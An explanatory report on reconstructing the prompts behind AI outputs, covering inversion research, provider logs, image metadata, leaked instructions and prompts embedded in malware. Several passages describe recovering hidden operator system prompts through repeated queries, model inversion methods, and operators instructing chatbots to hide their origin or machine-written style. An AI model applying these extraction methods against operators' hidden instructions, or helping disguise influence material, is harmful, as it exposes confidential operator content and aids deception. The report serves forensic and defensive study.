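# Reconstructing the Instructions Behind an AI Output

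## What can be reconstructed, and from what evidence

Prompt reconstruction is the attempt to find out what instructions led to an AI model's output. In the simplest case, an investigator has one text, such as a fraudulent email, knows that a chatbot wrote it, and wants to find out what someone asked the chatbot for.

A good answer might be "a message from a bank that warns of a locked account". The investigator may be able to recover that much, or more, depending on how much of the request left a trace in the email and what other evidence is available. Both depend on how a language model turns a request into text.

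### How a prompt becomes an output

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it produces an output. The user usually writes only part of it, called the user prompt. This follows a system prompt, which the operator (the company or person who built the product on a model) writes and usually keeps hidden. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps, supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. The prompt also includes earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files and web pages the model has looked up.

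OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, divides the hidden part of the prompt into "system" messages from OpenAI and "developer" messages from the operator. Users may not know that either exists, and operators may not know what OpenAI has added to their instructions. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software also cuts older material, and the user may not notice. So even someone who saved every word they typed may not have the exact prompt the model received.

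The model handles all this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. At each position, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 100,277 tokens and the hidden state has an estimated 4,600 or so numbers.

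Given the prompt "What is the capital of Colombia?", a toy model whose vocabulary holds only Bogotá, Medellín and Cali might assign them logits of 5, 2.5 and 1.5. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 90%, 7% and 3%. Many systems also have a temperature setting, which divides the logits before this step. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 10, 5 and 3, and Bogotá's probability rises to about 99%.

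The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

P(output | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Because of sampling, one prompt can produce many different outputs. Different prompts can also produce the same output, which is the harder problem for an investigator. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2", so an investigator who sees only the "2" cannot tell which prompt produced it.

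Reconstruction is more complicated for models that reason before answering, because the visible answer depends on the model's chain of thought as well as on the prompt. OpenAI shows users and operators at most a summary of the chain of thought, so nobody outside the company can read the full text.

### Wording, substance and purpose

The question "What did somebody ask for?" can mean at least three things. An investigator may want the exact wording of the prompt, the substance of the request, or the person's purpose in making it. People often confuse these, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unanswered.

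For the fraudulent email, the substance might be "an urgent message in the name of a bank, with a link". The person could have worded that request in many ways, and the exact wording hardly matters for most investigations. It matters more if the dispute is about a detail, such as whether the user named a particular victim or whether an operator's system prompt contained a particular instruction. Even a perfect reconstruction would not establish the person's purpose, because a fraudster and a company's security trainer could type exactly the same prompt.

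Experiments also show that a reconstruction can keep the general form of a prompt while getting its details wrong. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal statement of the problem and described a model trained to predict prompts from token probabilities. One original prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year that he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstruction kept the structure of the question but changed every name, asking whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in the year that J. D. Salinger published it. That might be enough for a teacher who wants to know what kind of homework question a student pasted in, but it would badly mislead a court that wants to know whom a prompt mentioned, especially because the wrong version reads so naturally.

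Some research looks only for a prompt that could produce the output, which is a looser goal than any of these. *Was it Slander?* (2024) distinguishes finding the input that produced the output from finding any input that makes the output at least as probable. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) defines inversion in the looser way, as finding any prompt whose output falls within some tolerance of the observed one. This is a sensible goal for a company that wants to block every prompt that leads to a harmful reply, but a prompt found this way may not be the one that was actually used.

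### Levels of access

How much anyone can recover depends mostly on what they hold besides the output.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Anyone who received or found it | A single draw from the model |
| Many replies from a live system | Any user of the product, including auditors and journalists | Repeated draws under the same system prompt |
| Token probabilities | The provider, anyone who runs the model themselves, developers on some paid interfaces | The chances of tokens that did not come up |
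| The model's weights | The provider; for open-weight models, everyone | A way to calculate how probable a candidate prompt makes the output |
| Hidden states | The provider, and any machine that shares the computation or stores its results | A numerical trace of the particular prompt |
| Logs | The provider, and often the operator | A record of the prompt, or of part of it |

Collecting many replies helps far more with reconstructing system prompts than user prompts. A chatbot's system prompt usually stays in place from one conversation to the next, so an auditor can keep asking questions, and every answer carries some information about it. A user prompt from someone else's past conversation is no longer in the system, so new queries reveal nothing more about it. Ye and colleagues reflect this difference in their experiments by giving the attacker a single output when the target is a user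 prompt and replies to eight queries when it is a system prompt. Methods also differ in how many outputs they need. Suhail and colleagues report that Output2prompt, an earlier text-only method, needs about 64 outputs per prompt, while their own method works from one.

Token probabilities carry more information than the text does. Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the likely tokens had nearly the same probabilities as before. Small differences remained, but mostly among tokens that were very unlikely to appear, so the text alone would almost never show them.

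Outsiders are losing this kind of access, at least to the best-known commercial models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that Google's Gemini interface for developers would return log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer later reported, in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error that OpenAI's interface gives for several GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a way to call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. It lists the request for log-probabilities as "ignored" and the field for them in the reply as always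 empty. The logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the score of a given token, is also listed as ignored. Morris and colleagues had used it to work out probabilities that an interface did not report.

Probabilities reveal a hidden prompt only when the model computes them with that prompt in place, such as when an operator's product passes them on to its users. A developer with ordinary paid access to the same model, but without the hidden prompt, can only try out guesses.

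The weights also contain no record of anyone's request, since they are the same for every user. But an investigator who has them can calculate exactly how probable the observed output would have been under a candidate prompt. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Ye and colleagues point out that the companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek publish weights and also run public chat services on those models, so an outsider can collect replies from the service and study their own copy of the same model. The investigator has to know which version of the model wrote the text and what system prompt preceded the request, because both affect the probabilities.

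Hidden states are different because they come from one run on one prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, different input texts lead to different hidden states. In principle, the hidden states therefore determine the prompt exactly, while the output text does not. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts word for word from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using the most generous search settings. Their method also needs the model's weights, which they had. Few investigators will ever have hidden states to work from. They are available where a phone or laptop runs the early layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, or where a system stores hidden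 states of documents for later use.

Complete logs make inference unnecessary, but logs may be incomplete. An operator's log holds what the operator sent, so it can omit a system message that OpenAI inserted. Only the provider is in a position to have recorded everything.

### Weighing candidate prompts

Short of a log, the investigator has a list of candidate prompts and has to decide how much to believe each. Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

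P(prompt | output) ∝ P(prompt) × P(output | prompt)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(prompt) is the prior, the probability of that prompt before anyone looks at the output. P(output | prompt) is the likelihood, the probability that the model would answer this prompt with this output. The investigator multiplies the two for each candidate prompt, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

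Suppose the output is the single word "Bogotá". Morris and colleagues use this example and suggest a question about Colombia's capital as the natural guess. But other prompts would do. With invented numbers for three of them:

| Candidate prompt | Prior | Likelihood of "Bogotá" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Colombia? | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 66% |
| What is the largest city of Colombia? | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 33% |
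| Name any South American capital. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |

The output "Bogotá" is evidence against a request for any South American capital, because that request would usually have produced another city. It doesn't help distinguish a request for Colombia's capital from a request for its largest city, because both yield "Bogotá" with the same probability. The investigator concludes that the capital question is twice as likely only because they thought so beforehand. Someone who knew that the user was compiling population figures would set the priors differently and reach the opposite conclusion from the same word.

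A second reply of "Bogotá" to the same hidden prompt would push the South American question down to about 0.1% but leave the other two at two to one. The remaining tenth of the probability, which falls on other answers, could separate them if the wrong answers to a question about capitals differ from the wrong answers to a question about size. Token probabilities would show that difference, which makes them much more informative than another copy of the same answer.

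In the same figures, confidence falls as the target becomes more specific. There is about a 99% probability that the user asked about a Colombian city, since two of the three candidates fit, and a 66% probability that they asked for the capital. If there are ten equally likely ways to word that question, each has a probability of less than 7%, and there are surely more than ten. The table does not include the user's purpose, such as homework, a crossword or a holiday.

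All of this assumes that the true prompt is on the list. A user who asked which city El Dorado airport serves would also have got "Bogotá", but calculations limited to the three candidates can't identify that question.

Longer outputs provide stronger evidence, sometimes much stronger. Likelihoods multiply across tokens, so if one candidate makes each token of a 200-token text 5% more probable than its rival does, the combined ratio is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000 to one. That far outweighs a two-to-one prior. To get such a ratio, however, the investigator needs the right model, the right system prompt and an unedited output.

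The prior is easy to neglect because a model can calculate the likelihood directly. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) took 371 questions and answers and searched for prompts that would make a small language model give each answer. A search that used only the likelihood found nearly unreadable strings, which the paper calls pseudoprompts, that often made the answer more probable than the real question did. A prior would count against these strings because no person would have typed them. Adding one did not fully solve the problem, since a regularised version of the same search still ended in pseudoprompts when it started from random tokens. The paper's own method, which starts from a readable guess and changes a word or two at a time, produced the most natural questions of the methods compared, though with slightly lower likelihood.

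Their prior is a language model's estimate of how probable a question is as a piece of text, so it favours fluent English. It doesn't account for who was typing or what they had been doing that day, which limits its use in investigations.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers test their methods on prompts they already know, and they use four main scores to measure how close a reconstruction came. In the Bogotá example, the true prompt could be "What is the capital of Colombia?" and the reconstruction "What is the largest city of Colombia?" Each word counts as one token, and the question mark doesn't count.

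Exact match is the share of prompts that a method recovers word for word. For a single pair, it is either one or zero, and here it is zero.

Token F1 measures how many tokens the two prompts share, ignoring their order. Five of the seven words in the reconstruction occur in the true prompt (a precision of 71%), and five of the six words in the true prompt occur in the reconstruction (a recall of 83%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 77%. This score is high even though the reconstruction is a different question. "Name the Colombian capital" has the same meaning as the true prompt but scores only 40%, because the two share only the words "the" and "capital".

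BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures shared runs of words. It calculates the proportions of the reconstruction's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the reconstruction is shorter than the original. Here the proportions are 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 and 0/4. Because one proportion is zero, the BLEU score is zero, although many programs smooth the calculation and would report a small positive number.

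Cosine similarity is meant to capture meaning. A separate model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Papers often multiply it by 100. The score depends on which model converts the prompts, so the Bogotá pair has no single correct value, but two short questions about a Colombian city would probably score high.

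High cosine similarity scores are easy to get. Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts after seeing a few examples, and its guesses reached a cosine similarity of 78 with a token F1 of only 19 and no exact matches. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out of their paper because scores tend to be too high to distinguish good methods from poor ones. Scores may also not be comparable across papers, since Morris and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used different models to convert text into vectors.

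Reconstructions recover a prompt's meaning better than its wording, and the difference is largest for system prompts, which are long and contain many separate requirements. On a test set of 500 system prompts, the method of Ye and colleagues reached an average cosine similarity of 92.8 but matched only two prompts exactly (0.4%). Morris and colleagues got similar results from text alone on shorter prompts, with a cosine similarity of 90, a token F1 of 65 and no exact matches.

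All four scores need the true prompt for comparison, so the investigator with the fraudulent email cannot calculate any of them. The scores measure how well a method did on other people's prompts, and they can improve without the reconstruction getting closer to what somebody typed.

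## Looking for a surviving record of the prompt

An investigator should look for a record of the prompt before trying to infer it, since an inferred prompt usually gets the wording wrong. The search is urgent because providers delete logs, websites correct their articles, and image files lose their hidden data when people repost them.

The person who typed the prompt may still have it and may disclose it, as an expert witness did in litigation involving 3M. People under investigation have less reason to help, and a screenshot of a chat is easy to fake. The prompt may also survive in the provider's logs or in whatever the output ended up in, such as an image file, a web page or software.

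### Provider logs

When someone uses a hosted chatbot, both the prompt and the reply pass through the provider's computers, and the provider may store them. If the fraudulent email came from such a service, the provider could search any stored replies for the email and read the prompt that produced it. An outsider would need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to get that prompt.

The simplest method is to search for a distinctive sentence word for word, which works if nobody edited the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned, gives examples from Russian state media. A post by Sputnik Africa on X was identical to text Claude had written for one of the banned users. Headlines from RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's versions, so a search for the exact headline would have missed them. Anthropic started from stored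 replies and looked for them in public, whereas most investigators start from the published text, but the comparison is the same.

Edited text has to be searched for by similarity. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes that providers offer such a search to detect AI-written text. The provider converts the suspect text and every stored output into vectors, calculates the suspect text's cosine similarity to each output, and keeps the highest score. If that score is above a chosen threshold, the provider concludes that its model wrote the text. A lower threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more human writing, so the researchers set it to flag 1% of human-written texts.

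They also tried BM25, an older search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In that version, the score is the token F1 between the suspect text and its best match.

To test both, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and trained it on different English translations of the same novels. At its strongest setting, it changes roughly 60% of the words and reorders the content. They used it to paraphrase long answers by GPT-3.5, then searched for the paraphrases in a database of 3,000 outputs. BM25 detected 96.2% of them and the vector method 85.1%. OpenAI's classifier, since withdrawn, judged the text without a database and caught 38.1%. BM25 probably did better than the vector method because a paraphrase has to keep names and other unusual words.

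A larger test used 15 million outputs from another model. As the database grew from one million outputs to 15 million, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service may handle millions of queries a day, so 15 million outputs is only days of traffic. The Wikipedia result suggests that a search through months of traffic would miss a larger share of outputs.

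These rates are upper limits on how often a provider would find the right prompt. The test counted a success whenever the best match scored above the threshold, even if it wasn't the output that DIPPER had paraphrased. That is enough to decide whether a model wrote something, but recovering the prompt requires finding the right conversation. A large provider might have stored thousands of similar emails about locked bank accounts, so a person has to compare the closest matches and rule out any that the model wrote after the email in question was sent.

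Short texts are harder still. With 20-word queries, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases, and its performance levelled off only at about 50 words. Much of the misuse that providers report consists of short comments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably in China, that generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Plenty of real people make the same complaint, so a similarity search for one such comment could return many unrelated conversations.

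Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of detection methods, reports a later test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that it is unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning. If they didn't, they would no longer convey a fraudster's message. Rewriting also weakens detectors that work without a database. According to *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, some that were nearly perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers lost 12 to 13 percentage points when the answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased.

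None of this helps if no provider stored the output. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with any company, although the computer itself may hold one. A failed search therefore proves little, because the text could have come from a private model, another company's model, or a conversation the provider has already deleted.

The record of one job may also be split across several companies' logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, and OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. Anthropic describes a similar case in Bangladesh, where one man's program used Claude to produce fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Claude does not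 generate images, so Anthropic thinks he probably took those prompts elsewhere. An investigator with one of the resulting pictures might find its prompt in Anthropic's logs, stored as a reply from Claude.

A provider's log is hard for outsiders to forge, but it identifies an account, which may not show who sent the prompt. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. In another case from the same report, hackers spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from one of their victims, so their requests would have looked like the victim's own. A third group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. A customer could sincerely believe they had used Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of their requests.

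### Image files

Some image generators save the prompt in the picture file. By default, AUTOMATIC1111's web interface for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, writes the prompt into a text field of each PNG it creates. The same field holds the negative prompt (what the picture should avoid), the model's name, the number of processing steps and the seed, which fixes the random noise that the model starts from. ComfyUI, another tool, stores the whole chain of processing steps so that a user can load the picture into the program and continue working. Anyone with the original file can read all this in a free metadata viewer.

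These fields are plain text with no signature, so anyone can rewrite them or copy them from one picture to another. But an investigator can check them by running the recorded model with the same prompt, settings and seed, which should produce nearly the same picture, with small differences between graphics cards. If the pictures match, the record is very likely genuine. If not, somebody may have forged the fields, the user may have retouched the picture, or the investigator may be missing an add-on the user had installed.

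Several commercial services, including ChatGPT and Adobe Firefly, attach a provenance manifest to their images under an industry standard called C2PA. The manifest is a signed list of statements about the file, such as which software made it and when. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the image, so software can detect a change to either the image or the manifest. A manifest usually doesn't include the prompt, but it names the tool, so the investigator knows which company to ask for its logs.

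Both sorts of record are easy to lose. Social networks commonly recompress uploaded pictures and drop the metadata, and screenshots never contain it, so it helps to ask the sender for the original file. Some people also delete metadata on purpose. Anthropic found that operators of influence campaigns removed it, along with internal codenames, before delivering their material. Missing metadata is therefore not evidence that a person made the picture.

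### Instructions left in published text

An article on a website rarely carries hidden fields of this kind, but its publisher sometimes pastes in the prompt or the model's notes by accident. In May 2024, Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, described a Russia-linked network it called CopyCop, whose websites posed as American, British and French news outlets. The network copied articles from real media and used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. Some of the rewritten articles went online with the instructions still attached. One instruction asked for a conservative rewrite that opposed the Macron government's liberal policies and sided with working-class French people. Other articles included a model-written note on the slant of the rewrite, which was cynical about NATO and favourable to Russia and Donald Trump.

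The pasted instruction is part of the prompt, while the model's note is a paraphrase that can misstate or omit instructions.

Leftover text from ordinary chatbot conversation reveals less. In November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a report on car sales that still included a chatbot's offer to write a snappier version in a front-page style. The offer shows that someone had put the story through a chatbot, probably to edit it, but the request is missing. *Dawn* acknowledged editing the report with AI and removed the line from the online version, so later readers would have needed the printed page or an archived copy to see it.

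Anyone can look for such fragments with a search engine. A screenshot of one is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. A copy in an independent web archive is much stronger evidence. If the same instruction appeared in dozens of articles on one site, it would be hard to explain as an outsider's hoax.

The method finds only careless publishers, and some are becoming more careful. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking operator who wrote material for a radio station in the Central African Republic pushed Claude to drop the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. In 2025, Recorded Future reported that CopyCop had moved to its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3. No provider logs the prompts sent to those versions, so leaked fragments may be the only record outsiders ever see.

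### Prompts inside malicious software

Malicious software that calls a language model while it runs usually carries its instructions with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified two such malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which have a model write malicious scripts during an attack. The code can differ each time, which makes the software hard to recognise in the usual way. But SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, pointed out in *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025) that the program generally has to contain its prompts and an API key, the password that gives it access to a provider's model.

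Its researchers first searched for keys, which follow recognisable patterns at the large providers. They went through a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and found more than 7,000 that contained keys. Almost all of these files were harmless, and many probably came from developers who had left a key in their software by mistake.

The researchers could sort the files better by searching them for prompts. They extracted text with the typical structure of a prompt, had a language model score how malicious it seemed, and read the highest-scoring prompts. They found many hacking tools this way, including programs that write attack code and one designed to add security flaws to sound software.

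An investigator who finds a surviving prompt can read what its author wanted the model to do. For example, the prompt in PROMPTSTEAL, which SentinelLABS links to the Russian hacking group APT28, instructs the model to act as a Windows administrator and reply only with commands that gather information.

Even so, the file holds only a template, not the full prompt from any particular attack. In PromptLock, another program that SentinelLABS studied, one prompt has blanks for a server address and a file name, which the program fills in as it runs. The file also lacks the model's replies. A provider's log could contain both the full prompt and the replies. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises Google's findings on HonestCue, malware that uses Gemini to generate code that downloads a further malicious program. Because these requests go to Google's own model, Google could have recorded them.

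Anyone with the file can try to extract its prompts, although in practice this is work for security specialists. The program's author can make it harder by encrypting the prompts or having the program download them at startup, and could also plant a misleading prompt. The keys in the file are poor evidence of who the author is. PROMPTSTEAL contained 284 keys, all from a leak that researchers had observed in 2023, so tracing them would lead an investigator to the people whose keys had leaked.

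The author's purpose can also stay unclear when the prompts are available to read. SentinelLABS found a program it named MalTerminal, which prompts GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It calls an OpenAI service that the company retired in November 2023, so it may be the earliest known malware of this type. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used or sold it, and they left open whether it was a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing. The security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project.

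### Misuse reports as evidence of what somebody asked

Outsiders mostly learn about logged prompts from the reports that providers publish when they ban accounts. These reports cover only some of the misuse that providers detect. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. A broader Anthropic study looked at 832 accounts connected with malicious cyber activity, but it too covered only accounts the company had already banned.

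The reports also combine logged prompts with other evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on activity in Gemini, investigations of break-ins at companies and the group's own research. The November edition also covers other companies' AI tools, for which Google would not normally have the logs. Anthropic says it can watch an influence operation take shape in Claude, but depends on public sources and other companies' data once the material is in circulation.

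OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, makes the division unusually easy to follow, because it has separate sections for "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity". OpenAI had banned a group of accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The main findings rest on different evidence:

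| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The users wrote in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian | Logged prompts |
| One user repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what certain Telegram channels were doing | Logged prompts |
| Posts written by ChatGPT appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | Logged replies, matched to public posts |
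| 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies | Comparison with originals elsewhere on the web |
| Some website text probably began in a Slavic language | A phrase on the website |
| Most posts had few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Public counts |

An article about German politics contained the phrase "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their coalition of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. OpenAI reasons that an English or German writer was unlikely to use the word, so it was probably a failed machine translation.

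An investigator who had tried to infer prompts from the website's articles would have wasted the effort. OpenAI says its models did not generate the articles or the site's reports on individual countries. It doesn't explain how it knows this, though searching stored replies would be the obvious way. Such a search would not rule out that another company's model wrote them.

A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. Even with the logs, OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

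Readers can check much of the outside evidence, since OpenAI links to the original articles. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds to this evidence by reporting that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliated. But OpenAI describes the prompts without printing them, so readers have to trust its account of what the users asked for.

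Even an exact log can mislead if the users were not truthful. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian campaign, this time in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. The logs therefore contained the operators' descriptions of their achievements, and people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

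OpenAI had to look elsewhere to find out how much of it was true. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the operators had also used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks and to script audio recordings. Some of these fakes appeared online, and some false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

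## Inferring a prompt from text alone

If no record of the prompt turns up, the investigator usually has only the finished text. The text often reveals the subject of the request, because models tend to repeat the user's terms and answer in the form the user wanted. But the model also adds material, and nothing in the text marks which details came from the prompt. A fraudulent email that gives the customer 24 hours to respond could come from a prompt that set this deadline or from one that only asked for an urgent tone.

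Comparing several answers to the same prompt helps separate what the prompt required from what the model added. The requirements should appear in most of the answers, while the additions vary.

### Training an inverter on many outputs

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, built a method called output2prompt on this idea. They took 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, a collection of about two million, and had Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, answer each one 64 times at a high temperature so that the answers would vary. They then trained T5, a small language model with 222 million parameters, to assign a higher probability to the true prompt given its 64 answers. The trained model can then take answers to a prompt it has never seen and generate a best guess at that prompt.

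One of their examples shows why the extra answers matter. The hidden prompt asked which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. All three printed answers name coal, but one labels it option D, although the prompt had only three options and no letters. Someone who saw only that answer might conclude that the question had at least four lettered options, a mistake the other two answers correct.

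Reading 64 answers at once takes a lot of memory, because a transformer normally compares every token with every other. With 64 answers of 64 tokens each, that is about 16.8 million pairs. Output2prompt processes each answer separately and combines the results afterwards, which reduces the number to about 262,000. This makes it somewhat less accurate, as it recovered 21.1% of prompts word for word, while a version that compared all the tokens recovered 25.0%.

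Those figures come from 1,000 test prompts and the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Token F1 was 79.5 and cosine similarity was 96.7. The inverter did better on the base version, which continues a text instead of acting as a chatbot, and recovered 41.0% of its prompts exactly. Using 256 answers instead of 64 made almost no difference.

The results were much worse under less favourable conditions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the inverter to answers from GPT-3.5 without retraining it, exact match fell to 9.0%. On ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that users shared from their ChatGPT conversations, exact match was close to zero even for Llama 2's answers, and token F1 was 29.5. The main test had drawn its prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, so the inverter had already learned what a typical prompt there looked like, but real users' prompts are less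 predictable.

An investigator will rarely have 64 answers to one user prompt. The most likely exception is when a program sends the same instructions repeatedly, as the Bangladeshi fake-news operation apparently did.

### Guessing, testing and revising

Without an inverter, the obvious approach is to paste the text into a chatbot and ask what prompt produced it. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5. Given one answer about start-up ideas, the model guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which were in the actual prompt. Given five answers to the same prompt, it left out these topics and included more of the actual prompt's content.

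Their full method adds a search inspired by genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them and discard the worst. It starts with five answers and asks the language model for five candidate prompts. The model then answers each candidate, and the software measures how many words each new answer shares with each of the five originals. A candidate's score is halfway between its average and highest overlap. The highest overlap gets extra weight because even the true prompt, run again, might produce an answer that resembles only one of the originals.

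Next, the model describes how each candidate's answer differs from the originals and uses that description to revise the candidate. Revised candidates replace lower-scoring ones. After five rounds, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the reconstruction. This takes about 230 queries per prompt but no training, so anyone with ordinary paid access to a chatbot could do it.

It is harder to establish how well Li and Klabjan's method works, because the score depends on which model converts the prompts into numbers for comparison. On a mixed set of 100 prompts answered by GPT-3.5, the same reconstructions had a cosine similarity to the original prompts of 90.1 with one OpenAI model and 71.2 with another. In their tests, the method beat output2prompt by an average of 6.2% on Llama 2's answers and 10.9% on GPT-3.5's.

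Suhail and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran both methods on ShareGPT prompts and a much smaller target model. The prompts recovered by Reverse Prompt Engineering had a cosine similarity of only 65.3 to the originals, compared with 89.4 for the best version of output2prompt. But when run through the target model, the Reverse Prompt Engineering prompts produced answers with a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the original answers. The search had apparently found prompts that produced similar answers but were not very close to what people had typed, which is natural for a method that scores candidates by their answers.

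Identifying a prompt's exact wording is hard even when the options include it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) showed language models one of their own answers and asked them to pick, without reasoning first, which of several paraphrased prompts had produced it. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 61%. It is unclear how good this is, because the main text describes five options while the instructions in the appendix list three. Guessing would give 20% with five options and 33% with three, so the weakest models may have done little better than chance.

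### Using the target model's own representations

The method of Ye and colleagues can work from a single answer, but it needs the target model's weights. They reason that a model which turns prompts into answers already contains much of the information needed to recover prompts from answers. Simply feeding answers back into GPT-2 was not enough to extract the prompts, however, and gave a BLEU score below 5.

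A language model first converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ye and colleagues add a small encoder that reads the answer and produces lists of numbers in the same format. The target model receives these along with the answer's ordinary embeddings and writes a prompt. Training changes only the encoder's weights.

Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder learns to produce similar representations for answers to the same prompt and different ones for answers to different prompts. This teaches it to ignore differences that come only from random sampling. In the second, it trains on pairs of answers and prompts, learning to produce representations from which the target model can write the original prompt. Training uses four answers per prompt, but the finished system needs only one to infer a prompt.

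They tested it on eight collections of user prompts, using 15,000 prompts from each for training and 500 for testing. The target model was the same chat version of Llama 2 that Zhang and colleagues had used.

| Method, given one answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant latent space | 10.4% | 65.9 | 82.1 |
| output2prompt | 4.0% | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o, shown four examples | 4.3% | 51.7 | 75.3 |

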